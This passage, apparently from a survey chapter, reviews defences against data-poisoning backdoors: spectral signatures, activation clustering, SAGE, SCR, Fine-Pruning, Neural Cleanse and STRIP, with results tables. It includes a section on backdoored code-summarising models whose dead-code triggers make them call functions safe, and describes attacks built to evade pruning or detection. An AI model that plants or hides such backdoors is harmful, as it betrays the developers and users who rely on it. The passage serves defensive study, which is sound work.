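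4. Score each image by how far it lies from the average in that direction, squared: $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned samples that the developer expects.
6. Train a new network from scratch on what is left.

The direction $v$ is the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred representations. Its singular value $s$ measures the total variation in that direction, and $s^2$ is the sum of all the scores $\tau_i$. Steps 2 to 5 are run for every label, so the developer doesn't need to know which one the attacker chose.

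Two examples on CIFAR-10 show the trace the poison leaves. In both, the attacker altered a pixel in each poisoned image and changed its label, from airplane to "bird" in one example and from car to "cat" in the other.

| Images under the label | Top singular value | Second singular value |
|---|---|---|
| Birds only | 1,194 | 1,116 |
| Birds and poisoned airplanes | 1,613 | 1,207 |
| Cats only | 1,017 | 892 |
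| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 |

The scores add up to $s^2$, so their total rose by 83% for the birds and more than tripled for the cats. Most of the increase was in a single direction. The class average hardly moved. For the birds, the poison shifted it by 6.2, while the average vector was about 79 long.

The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poison, because photographs of birds differ so much. Simpler measures of the representations, such as the length of each vector, left a large overlap between clean and poisoned images. The method worked on many of the network's later layers, and Tran and colleagues report results for the layer that worked best on average.

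### How far apart the two groups must be

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the images under one label is poisoned. Let $\mu_D$ be the average representation of the clean images and $\mu_W$ that of the poisoned ones, and suppose that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

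With 5% of the class poisoned, the right-hand side is $120\sigma^2$, so the averages must be about $11\sigma$ apart. With 1% poisoned, it is $600\sigma^2$, and they must be about $24.5\sigma$ apart.

A smaller group has to be farther away because of how much variance it adds. Along the line joining the two averages, mixing the groups adds

$$\varepsilon(1 - \varepsilon)\,\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2$$

to the ordinary variation within each group. At the distances just given, this comes to 5.7$\sigma^2$ with 5% poisoned and 5.9$\sigma^2$ with 1%. The condition therefore requires the poison to add nearly six times as much variance as the images could have in any direction on their own, which makes the top singular vector point roughly from one group towards the other.

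The proof shows that there is a cut-off score with less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean images above it and all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned images above it. Because clean images far outnumber poisoned ones, nearly as many clean images as poisoned ones could score above the cut-off.

The condition is also stricter than necessary, so the method can work when it isn't met. The two examples above seem to fall short of it. If each had 500 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, as in their plots, then one image in 11 was poisoned, and the class average moved by an eleventh of the distance between the two groups. The airplanes were therefore about 68 from the birds. The clean birds' singular value implies a $\sigma$ of at least $1{,}194/\sqrt{5{,}000} \approx 17$, so the distance was only about $4\sigma$. For the cats it was about $5.6\sigma$. The condition requires $8.1\sigma$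 at this share of poison, yet every run with 500 poisoned images on this type of network left at most seven of them behind.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and the cost in clean images

The main experiments added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class. The trigger was a single pixel or a small X or L. The table shows six of the attacks that used 250 images. Success is the share of triggered test images from one source class that the network assigned to the target label.

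| Target label | Success before removal | Poisoned images left | Success after retraining | Same test on a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deer | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Retraining removed the backdoor in every case. The filter tended to find more of the poison when the attack had worked better, presumably because a network that has barely learned the trigger represents it only weakly. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) likewise notes that poisoned and clean images separate poorly on CIFAR-10 when the trigger is a single pixel. The 57 images left in the first row weren't enough to restore that backdoor, but 75 mislabelled images were enough to plant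 one in other experiments, so the margin may be small.

This method always removes some clean data along with the poison. With 250 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, the rule removes 375 images, so at least 125 of them are clean. In the first row, it found only 193 of the poisoned images, and the other 182 it removed were clean. Because the developer doesn't know the target label, the procedure removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, including at least 3,500 clean images in total, or 7% of the clean training set.

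On CIFAR-10 this loss did little harm. The retrained networks classified between 92% and 93% of clean test images correctly, about the same as a network trained on clean data. But CIFAR-10 has thousands of similar pictures in every class. In a smaller or more varied dataset, the method could remove the only examples of some rare kind, because it removes the images that differ most from the rest of their class.

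The developer also has to guess how much poison to expect. A developer who expects 100 poisoned images when there are 250 will remove 150 images and leave at least 100 poisoned ones behind. Guessing high is safer but discards more clean data.

Variety within a class could also be a problem because it raises $\sigma$. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and poisoning it with images of cars. The filter still found every poisoned image in the merged class. This may be because training no longer required the network to distinguish cats from dogs once they shared a label.

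### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the same difference in representations but look for groups instead of a direction. (This is a different Chen from the one who tested the glasses.)

They also train on the suspect data first. They then take the last hidden layer's activations for all images with a given label and compress each vector to ten numbers using independent component analysis, which finds statistically independent patterns in data. Next they divide the images into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres so that the images are as close as possible to the nearer one. K-means produces two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the developer still has to decide whether the division separates poisoned images from clean ones.

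Chen and colleagues propose three ways to decide:

- **Relative size.** Clean classes tend to split more or less evenly, while poison forms a small cluster. This requires a limit on how much of a class the attacker can have poisoned.
- **Silhouette score.** This standard measure is high when two clusters fit the data well. A high score suggests poison, and the smaller cluster is then the suspect.
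- **Reclassification.** The developer trains a new network without one of the clusters and uses it to classify the images left out. Clean images should mostly get the label they came with, and mislabelled images should mostly get the label of the class they really show.

For the last test, reclassification, let $l$ be the number of left-out samples that get their own label and $p$ the number that get the most common other label. The cluster counts as poisoned if $l/p$ is below a threshold, normally 1. In ten comparisons on digits, road signs and film reviews, this ratio was never above 0.13 for a poisoned cluster or below 3.54 for a clean one. The other two tests, which use cluster size and silhouette score, gave overlapping results. One clean class of digits split 30 to 70, almost the same as a class of road signs that was 30% poisoned. That road-sign class also had the same silhouette score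 with and without poison. Reclassification is clearly the best of the three tests, although it takes longer because it needs another round of training.

On MNIST with 10% of each class poisoned, activation clustering put 99.97% of the images in the right group. Clustering the raw pixels got only 58.6% right, which is worse than labelling every image clean. Activation clustering made no mistakes on road signs with stickers or on film reviews that ended in a made-up signature. It also did well when the target class combined several digits or when the poison came from several classes.

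These tests used a lot of poison, from 10% to 33% of a class. Chen and colleagues couldn't plant a backdoor in the road-sign network with 10% or less, so they couldn't test the method there on the small amounts used in later attacks, some of which poison less than 1% of a class.

K-means can miss the poisoned images when their share $\varepsilon$ is small, because it splits the images so as to reduce their average squared distance to their cluster centres. Separating the poisoned images reduces this average by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2$, the same quantity that governs spectral signatures. Compressing the vectors first changes the distances but not the dependence on $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is tiny, separating birds in flight from birds on the ground may reduce the average more, and k-means will then produce that split instead.

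Both methods depend on a similar separation between poisoned and clean samples. Spectral signatures require the developer to set an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, and they remove images from every class, even clean ones. Activation clustering with reclassification needs no such limit and removes nothing from a class if it classifies both clusters as clean. However, it works only if the poisoned samples form their own cluster and the new network can classify them by what they really show.

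Reclassification also lets the developer keep the poisoned images, because it identifies the class they came from. Chen and colleagues corrected the labels and continued training. On MNIST this removed the backdoor in 14 passes through the corrected images, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset to train from scratch.

Both methods assume that the data comes in classes. A speech recogniser produces sentences, so it has no target class to divide. To test activation clustering on one, *Where Do Backdoors Live?* therefore created an artificial class of 10,000 clean recordings and 500 poisoned ones.

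Uneven class sizes can also make poisoned images harder to detect. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested activation clustering on versions of MNIST in which the target class was larger than each of the other nine. It found 61.8% of the poisoned images when the target class was twice the size of the others, 31.5% at 100 times the size and 0.1% at 200 times. The last figure may have another cause, since two other filters also flagged almost no images at that size, whether poisoned or clean. Lin and colleagues propose testing each image separately by adding random noise to it and measuring how much the network's probabilities change. The theory is that noise weakens the effect of a trigger less than that of a photograph's ordinary features.

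### Why correct labels make detection harder

Unlike the real birds, a frog mislabelled as a bird has the trigger and looks like a frog. Chen and colleagues think their method works largely because of the frog's own features. The network has learned to tell frogs from birds, so it represents the poisoned frogs as similar to other frogs and different from the birds.

A label-consistent attack removes that second difference. A poisoned sample that shows a real bird has the features of a bird, so only the trigger distinguishes it from a clean one. The reclassification test may then fail, because if a new network correctly labels the left-out birds as birds, the cluster gets a high ratio, which is the sign of clean data. Strongly perturbed birds might still be misclassified and reveal the attack. If the attacker also keeps the trigger out of the training data, the network cannot learn it directly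 from a poisoned image.

Saha and colleagues tested spectral signatures on their hidden-trigger attack and helped the defender by revealing which class was poisoned. They used ten pairs of ImageNet classes, with 800 clean and 100 poisoned images in the target class of each pair. For each pair, the filter flagged the 135 images with the highest scores. It caught none of the poisoned images in eight pairs, 55 in another and 8 in the last.

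This is worse than guessing. Choosing 135 of the 900 images at random would find 15 poisoned ones on average, or 150 over the ten pairs, whereas the filter found 63. In most pairs, the poisoned images were closer to the class average than many of the clean ones, at least in the direction the filter used. That direction probably reflected an ordinary difference between photographs of the class, such as pose or background.

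Spectral signatures rely on training to strengthen the trigger's effect on the representations. In this test, as in the main attack, the victim trained only the last layer of the network and froze the rest, so the poison couldn't change the representations. The result therefore doesn't show that spectral signatures fail against hidden triggers in general.

The test still fairly represents a developer who reuses a frozen network and filters the data with it, which is also the setting where the hidden-trigger attack works best. Training the whole network might bring out a signature, but the attack almost never succeeds on networks trained from scratch, so the filter might have no backdoor to detect. A nearest-neighbour defence, like the one proposed against feature collisions, seems more promising for this attack.

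*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of correct-label attacks on networks trained from scratch. It tests several filters on CIFAR-10 against *NARCISSUS* and three attacks from *Wicked Oddities*, which add different triggers to the most unusual images in the target class. Each attack poisoned 10% of that class. SPECTRE, one of the filters, refines spectral signatures. It estimates how clean representations vary and uses this to rescale the representations, so that ordinary variation is less likely to hide the poison.

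| Attack | Success with no filter | After activation clustering | After SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NARCISSUS* | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| *Wicked Oddities*, *BadNets* trigger | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% |
| *Wicked Oddities*, blended trigger | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% |
| *Wicked Oddities*, wave trigger | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% |

Correct labels don't always defeat these filters. Both did well against *NARCISSUS*, though they lowered clean accuracy by about five points. Activation clustering did nothing against the other three attacks. The *NARCISSUS* trigger is a single pattern that strongly suggests the target class, which may have made the poisoned images' representations similar. The other attacks use unusual images that already differ from one another before the attacker adds anything, so they are less likely to form one tight group.

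### Spectral detection for code models

Spectral signatures are also used to defend models that read code. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) studied models that summarise a Python function in a sentence. The attacker adds lines that never run, renames variables or makes other changes that don't affect what the code does. The backdoored model then describes any function with such a change as loading safely from disk. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 100% of the time even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

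Researchers had mostly run the filter on code models with one standard setting, which scores each sample along the top ten directions instead of one and removes 1.5 times as many samples as the attacker poisoned. Le and colleagues tried 28 settings against nine attacks, which combined three kinds of trigger with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10% of the training set. They report that another setting beat the standard one for six attacks, although for one of the six both settings reduced the attack's success rate to zero. The largest improvement was for a trigger made of varying dead code at a 5% poisoning rate, where the success rate after filtering fell from 100% with the standard setting to 4.3% with another.

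Le and colleagues found the best setting for each attack by retraining the model on the filtered data and measuring how often the backdoor still worked. That measurement requires knowing the trigger, so a real developer couldn't simply have picked the same settings. Their figures show how well the filter can work when tuned with full knowledge of the attack.

The number of directions made the clearest difference when there was little poison. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the average attack success rate after filtering was 97.8% with one to three directions and 10.8% with ten or more. The variance formula would suggest this result, because a small poisoned group adds little variance. Several kinds of ordinary variation may rank above it, and a filter that uses only the top few directions then misses it. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better, but the differences were smaller than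 the margins of error.

Even tuned settings sometimes failed to stop attacks. In a test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer and larger model, with 1% of the data poisoned, using 50 directions halved the success rates of two attacks, from 100% to 50% and from 25% to 12.5%. A third attack, which always adds the same code, still worked every time. The attacks succeeded at these rates even though more than 99.9% of the data the filter kept was clean.

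### Measuring what a filter leaves behind

That last result shows the problem with judging a filter by its recall, the share of poison it finds. Recall is popular because measuring it doesn't require retraining a model for every setting. Across all their tests, Le and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.31 between recall and how well the filter stopped the attack, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the settings in the same order. The share of kept samples that are clean had a correlation of 0.76, which makes sense because it reflects how much poison goes into the next round of training.

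The comparison is less convincing within a single poisoning rate. At 5%, the correlation was about zero for recall and 0.57 for the other measure. But when the number of poisoned samples and the number removed are both fixed, each measure determines the other, so they should rank the settings in almost the same order. Perhaps some triggers fitted into fewer functions than others, so the real number of poisoned samples varied. Neither measure helps a developer with a suspect dataset, because both require knowing which samples are poisoned.

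Mathematical guarantees for filters have a similar gap. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) splits a dataset with the help of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. If its scores would miss at most a share $\alpha$ of poisoned samples on average, then among $n$ independent ones the chance of missing more than $\alpha + \delta$ is at most

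$$e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

With 250 poisoned samples and $\delta = 0.1$, this is below 1%. With 20 samples, which can be enough for a *Checkerboard* backdoor, it is 67%, so the guarantee offers very little assurance against the smallest attacks. The theorem also assumes that the scores already separate the groups, and it covers only the split, not the attack's success rate afterwards.

Training loss can also help separate poisoned samples from clean ones. Networks usually learn poisoned samples more easily, so a low loss in a model trained on the suspect data is a warning sign. A trusted classifier gives the opposite ranking, with mislabelled samples having a high loss. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) points out that some clean samples have losses as low as those of poisoned samples, so no fixed threshold separates the groups exactly. Its method trains on the lowest-loss half of the data, which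 contains a higher share of poison, to strengthen the backdoor. The resulting model separates the two groups better, and the developer uses it to filter the full dataset before training a clean model.

### Starting from verified examples

Filters that start with no trusted data have to identify poisoned samples by whatever stands out in the training set. Han and colleagues assume that an expert has confirmed a few training samples as clean and a few as poisoned. On CIFAR-10, their method, SAGE, uses 20 confirmed clean images, two from each of the ten classes, and two confirmed poisoned images.

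A network can't learn to recognise poison from 22 images without simply memorising them. SAGE therefore trains a feature extractor on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, so that images with the same label get similar representations. It then compares every suspect image with the 22 verified ones. If $s(x, x_j)$ is the cosine of the angle between the representations of images $x$ and $x_j$, the poison score of $x$ is

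$$\frac{\sum_{j \in \text{poisoned}} e^{\tau s(x, x_j)}}{\sum_{j \in \text{verified}} e^{\tau s(x, x_j)}}$$

where $\tau$ sets how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes an image when its score is at least 0.5, meaning that the two poisoned examples together outweigh the 20 clean ones.

Unlike the network used in spectral signatures, SAGE's extractor never trains on the suspect data, so it can't have learned the trigger or strengthened its effect. SAGE works only if the poisoned images already resemble one another in a general-purpose representation.

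In tests of three attacks that target a single image and use no trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It removed between 769 and 995 images in total, so between a third and a half of the removed images were clean. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. EPIC, a filter that drops training images whose gradients are unlike those of other images, achieved the same 5% against one version of a gradient-matching attack, but it removed about 20,000 images, while SAGE removed about 900.

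For networks trained from scratch, clean accuracy fell from about 95% to 90% after SAGE. Losing a few hundred clean images can hardly explain the drop. In the same test, a nearest-neighbour filter that removed only about 225 images gave nearly the same accuracy as SAGE, so the networks with and without a filter may have been trained differently.

SAGE did less well against backdoors. It reduced the success rate of *NARCISSUS* from 91% to 13%, but the three *Wicked Oddities* attacks still succeeded 27%, 34% and 46% of the time. It did much better than activation clustering and kept clean accuracy at 94% or above, but an attacker would still have a usable backdoor. Another filter, FLARE, reduced the success rates of all three attacks to about 10% or less, but the resulting classifiers got only about half of ordinary images right, which few developers would accept.

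Finding the two poisoned examples may be the hardest part. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had correct labels. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned and an inspector spots 14% of the poisoned images, the inspector has to check about 1,400 images on average to find two. SAGE is better suited to a developer who already has evidence of an attack than to one checking a dataset as a precaution.

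The clean examples have to cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose them at random instead of taking the same number from each class, SAGE removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images, up from around 200. They did not test what happens if the expert mistakes a poisoned image for a clean one.

*SCR* needs only clean examples, but it needs more of them, at 30 per class, or 300 for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. It first trains a network on the suspect data. For each image, it then finds the mixture of clean examples from the same class whose representation is closest to the image's, and subtracts that representation. A bird in flight is compared with a mixture weighted towards other birds in flight, which removes much of the ordinary variation within the class. A large remainder for one image could just mean that the photograph is unusual, so *SCR* looks for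 a shift shared by many images with the same label and removes the images that lie far along it.

On each of three datasets, *SCR* found an average of more than 99.5% of the poisoned images across the attacks tested and wrongly flagged an average of fewer than 2% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, 2% would be about 1,000 clean images. Retraining on the filtered data brought the average attack success rate below 1%. The tests included one of the attacks designed specifically to avoid this kind of filter.

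These are the best results of any filter described here, but the main comparison covers only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time without a defence. It includes four correct-label attacks on CIFAR-10 but only one on the two datasets with more classes, because the other three didn't reach 80% there. *SCR* also looks for a class whose shift is unusually strong compared with the others, which is suited to detecting attacks with one target label and might work less well against attacks with several.

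## Testing and repairing a trained model

Someone who downloads a finished model, or gets one back from a hired trainer, has no training data to filter. They can still run the model on their own clean examples, and if they have its weights, they can also examine its activations and retrain it. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal a backdoor, so the methods in this table rely on a backdoor's other effects on the model.

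| Method | What the user needs | What it does | What it reports | What it assumes about the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Weights, clean examples | Removes neurons that clean inputs leave idle, then retrains | A repaired model, but no verdict | It uses idle neurons, or neurons that clean retraining will change |
| Neural Cleanse | Weights, clean examples | Searches for the smallest pattern that sends every image to a given class | Suspect classes and an approximate trigger | One small pattern works on every image |
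| STRIP | Output probabilities, clean examples | Blends each incoming image with others | A verdict on each input | The trigger still works in a blended image |
| HalluProbe | Weights, 100 clean images, known backdoored models to set a threshold | Provokes false image descriptions and counts the words in them | A verdict on the model | It makes one word more likely even without the trigger |

### Fine-Pruning: removing idle neurons

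Gu and colleagues found neurons in their traffic-sign network that were active on triggered images and nearly inactive on clean ones, but did not switch those neurons off. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a face-recognition network and a speech-recognition network, and tried removing the neurons.

The user runs clean inputs through the model and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. They then remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs has dropped by a set amount. The user doesn't need to know the trigger. The first neurons removed don't respond to any input, so the model behaves as before. The next ones respond only to the trigger, so removing them weakens the backdoor. Removing more neurons after that starts to lower clean accuracy.

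Pruning was allowed to lower clean accuracy by at most about 4 percentage points. It cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% on faces with sunglasses, from 77% to 13% on spoken digits with a noise pattern, and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs with a sticker. The backdoors failed only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. A user who stopped earlier would have kept the backdoor, and clean accuracy doesn't show when the backdoor is gone.

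Pruning alone also fails against an attacker who expects it. Liu and colleagues designed such an attack:

1. Train the network on clean data.
2. Remove the neurons that clean inputs leave idle.
3. Train the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the backdoor has to share neurons with ordinary classification.
4. Put the removed neurons back, with their biases lowered to keep them idle.

The user now prunes these decoys first, while the backdoor is among neurons that the model needs. On the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time pruning disabled the backdoor. On the speech network, reducing the attack's success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55 points instead of 4. The attack requires control of the training, so a hired trainer could use it but someone who only contributes data could not.

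Fine-tuning on clean examples can weaken a backdoor when clean inputs activate the neurons that carry it, because gradient descent can then change those neurons' weights. It often fails against an ordinary backdoor, because clean inputs barely activate the trigger neurons and their weights change little. Fine-Pruning therefore prunes the model first and then fine-tunes it.

| Network | Attack | Success with no defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
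|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Expects pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Expects pruning | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Expects pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-Pruning never lowered accuracy on clean inputs by more than 0.2 percentage points. It left the traffic-sign attack with a success rate of 28.8%. That attack aims for any wrong answer, so its success rate is the share of the network's clean accuracy that is lost when the sticker is added. Part of the 28.8% may have nothing to do with the backdoor, since in *BadNets* the sticker lowered accuracy by 8 points even for a network trained on clean data.

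Fine-tuning alone removed the face backdoor completely, which is odd if clean inputs don't activate the trigger neurons. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) later fine-tuned a backdoored network on clean images, using the same face dataset and network design, and the attack still succeeded 95.1% of the time. Their trigger was a white square instead of sunglasses, and they fine-tuned for one pass over a tenth of the training data, whereas Liu and colleagues continued until training converged. Either difference might explain the gap. Wang and colleagues also found that Fine-Pruning quickly lowered the performance of their traffic-sign network.

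Liu and colleagues concede that a cleverer attacker might beat the combination. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker chose, and it may reach a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly work, because it amounts to training from scratch, but they do not establish how much is needed.

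### Neural Cleanse: reconstructing the trigger

Fine-Pruning applies the same repair to every model without determining whether it had a backdoor. Wang and colleagues set out to detect backdoors and, where one existed, to reconstruct its trigger as an image.

One test for backdoors relies on the size of the pattern needed to change a model's output. In a clean model, a pattern that makes the network classify every image as "bird" usually has to cover much of the image. In a model with a "bird" backdoor, the trigger is enough, so the smallest pattern that works can't be larger than the trigger.

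For each class $c$, the user searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely):

$$\min_{m, \Delta} \; \sum_{x \in X} \mathcal{L}\big((1 - m) \cdot x + m \cdot \Delta,\; c,\; \theta\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

Here $X$ is the user's set of clean images, and the model's parameters $\theta$ stay fixed. The first term is low when the pattern makes the model classify the images as $c$. The second is the sum of the mask values, so an opaque 4 × 4 patch has a size of 16. The search adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs to keep more than 99% of the images with the pattern classified as $c$.

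The user then checks whether one class has an unusually small pattern. Suppose a model has ten classes, and the sizes are 58, 59, 60, 61, 62, 63, 64, 65 and 66 for nine of them and 12 for the tenth. The median is 61.5. The distances from the median have a median of their own, 2.5, and multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. The anomaly index of the tenth class is then

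$$\frac{|12 - 61.5|}{1.4826 \times 2.5} \approx \frac{49.5}{3.7} \approx 13.4$$

Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median. The largest pattern, with a size of 66, has an index of only 1.2. Medians matter here because the outlier would lower the mean and raise the standard deviation. The mean would be 57 and the standard deviation about 15, which would put the tenth class only 3 standard deviations from the mean.

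Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They poisoned four themselves using the *BadNets* method, on MNIST digits, German traffic signs and two sets of faces. They poisoned 10% to 20% of the training data, and the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face models from the Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs a trigger to activate particular neurons strongly. All six backdoored models had an index above 3, while the clean versions stayed below 2. These margins were narrower than in the example, with the face model for 1,283 people having an index of 3.9.

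The method also wrongly flagged 23 clean labels in that face model and one clean label in one of the Trojan models. Pattern sizes evidently don't follow a normal distribution closely. If they did, about 29 of 1,283 labels would fall below the cut-off by chance, which is close to the 23 flagged here, but the clean version of the model should also have had some, and it had none. Wang and colleagues go too far in reading an index above 3 as a probability of over 99.7% that the model has a backdoor. The figure describes how rare such an outlier would be among normally distributed sizes. The chance of a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are and on what else makes a class easy to reach.

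Checking all 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Stopping the search early for most labels, and finishing it only for the suspicious ones and a random sample for comparison, cut this to 1.3 hours with nearly the same index.

### Using the reconstructed trigger for repairs

In the four *BadNets* models, the reconstructed pattern appeared in the same place as the real trigger and was usually a little smaller. For the traffic signs, its size was 14.7, compared with 16 for the real trigger. In the two Trojan models, it appeared elsewhere and was less than a sixth of the real trigger's size. The search is for any small pattern that sets off the backdoor, which need not be the one the attacker used.

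To remove the backdoor, Wang and colleagues took a set of clean images, stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of them, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned the model on the whole set for one pass. They call this unlearning. The table compares it with the same fine-tuning on clean images alone.

| Backdoored model | Attack success before | After clean fine-tuning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
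| Digits | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 95.7% | 0.1% |
| 1,283 faces | 97.2% | 95.1% | 6.7% |
| 65 faces | 97.0% | 93.3% | 6.1% |
| Trojan Attack, square | 99.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |

An image with the trigger and a correct label directly contradicts a *BadNets* backdoor, which clean images rarely do. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.6 points, on the traffic signs. An approximate trigger was good enough for unlearning, but pruning needed a closer match. When the reconstructed trigger was used to choose 30% of the neurons to prune from the Trojan square model, its success rate fell to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Testing the repair only with the reconstructed trigger would have made it seem much more effective than it was.

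These repairs used clean examples from the original training set, usually a tenth of it. A user without that data would need a substitute. Detection worked about as well with test images, which is some reason to think that other correctly labelled images would work too.

### Triggers that Neural Cleanse misses

A larger trigger makes the pattern recovered for the target class larger, until it is no longer unusually small compared with the patterns for other classes. On traffic-sign images of 32 × 32 pixels, Wang and colleagues found that detection failed once the white square grew beyond 14 × 14, or 19% of the image. In a model that distinguished 1,283 faces, detection worked up to 39%, probably because a model with many classes needs a large pattern before it will assign every image to one uninfected class.

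Blended triggers cover the whole image, so their masks can be large even when the triggers are faint. At a strength of 0.2, a cartoon blended over 32 × 32 pixels gives a mask of size $0.2 \times 1{,}024 \approx 205$, slightly more than the 196 of a 14 × 14 square. The search might still find a smaller part of the cartoon that works as a trigger.

An attacker can also plant several backdoors. If many classes have small patterns, the median falls and none of them is an outlier. The method failed when more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes each had a trigger, but the reconstructed patterns were still correct, so a cautious user could inspect them or use all of them for unlearning. With nine triggers for the same class, one search found only one of them, but repeating the search and repair three times brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

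Some backdoors, like those of Saha and colleagues and of Souri and colleagues, work only on images from one source class, so a search for a pattern that works on every image may miss them. Wang and colleagues searched for a pattern for each pair of source and target classes, and this worked in a test with one such backdoor on MNIST. A model with 1,283 classes would need over 1.6 million of these searches, unless a faster way of dividing up the pairs works as they hope.

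Later tests found further weaknesses in Neural Cleanse. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, a 2022 study of faint triggers, one backdoored CIFAR-10 model had an index of 0.81, lower than the clean model's 1.32, and another had an index of 1.65. On Tiny-ImageNet, Neural Cleanse flagged a backdoored model but didn't find its true triggers. *BadEncoder* (2021) puts the backdoor in a pretrained feature extractor, and the classifiers built on it all had indexes below 2. Both tests were run by people presenting a new attack, who had an incentive to choose one that Neural Cleanse would miss, but the results still show that a model with a low index can contain a backdoor.

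The search can also fail without any action by the attacker. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), searching a CIFAR-10 model produced a pattern resembling an airplane. It made the model classify nearly every image as "airplane", although nobody had poisoned that class. The pattern is an adversarial perturbation that works on many images, and the method can distinguish it from a trigger only by its size. In other cases the search produces a poor pattern and misses even the simple patches it was designed to find.

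Abbasi and colleagues add triggers that differ from one image to the next. In one attack, a second network generates a new trigger for each image. In another, the trigger is a slight warping of the image. Neither fits the formula above, which is used to find one fixed pattern to lay over every image.

### STRIP: blending incoming images

A user can also wait for someone to use an unknown trigger instead of searching the model for it. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each incoming image with other images and checks whether the prediction changes. Blending a photograph of a frog with one of a truck should make the prediction less certain, but if the frog has a "bird" trigger on it, the model may still predict "bird" with high confidence. This test can detect the trigger because the attacker wants it to work on any image.

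The user makes $N$ blends of the incoming image $x$ with clean images. If $p_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$ for blend $n$, the score is the average entropy:

$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_i p_{n,i} \log_2 p_{n,i}$$

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a model's prediction. It is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one class and 1 when it splits the probability evenly between two classes. STRIP rejects an image if the entropy is too low.

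Gao and colleagues describe testing whether the predicted class varies between blends, but the formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend. A model that confidently predicted a different class for each blend would also score 0. In practice, the score still works because a blend of two clean photographs usually leaves the model unsure.

Users can set the threshold from clean images alone, by scoring them and choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate. On CIFAR-10, clean images had an average score of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the scores are normally distributed, a false-alarm rate of 1% gives a threshold of $0.97 - 2.33 \times 0.30 \approx 0.27$, close to the 0.28 that Gao and colleagues used.

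The tests of STRIP used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each backdoor, with 100 blends per image. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, STRIP missed no triggered images on CIFAR-10 or on German traffic signs. On MNIST it missed none with a heart-shaped trigger and 1.85% with a small square. The paper's text gives a miss rate of under 1% in every case, which its own results contradict. Raising the false-alarm rate to 3% cut the miss rate for the square to 0.75%. Clean digits scored only about 0.2 on average, so their scores were closer to those of triggered digits.

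Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs, and they added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that normally took 4.6. This delay applies to every image the model classifies, whereas a Neural Cleanse search is run only once.

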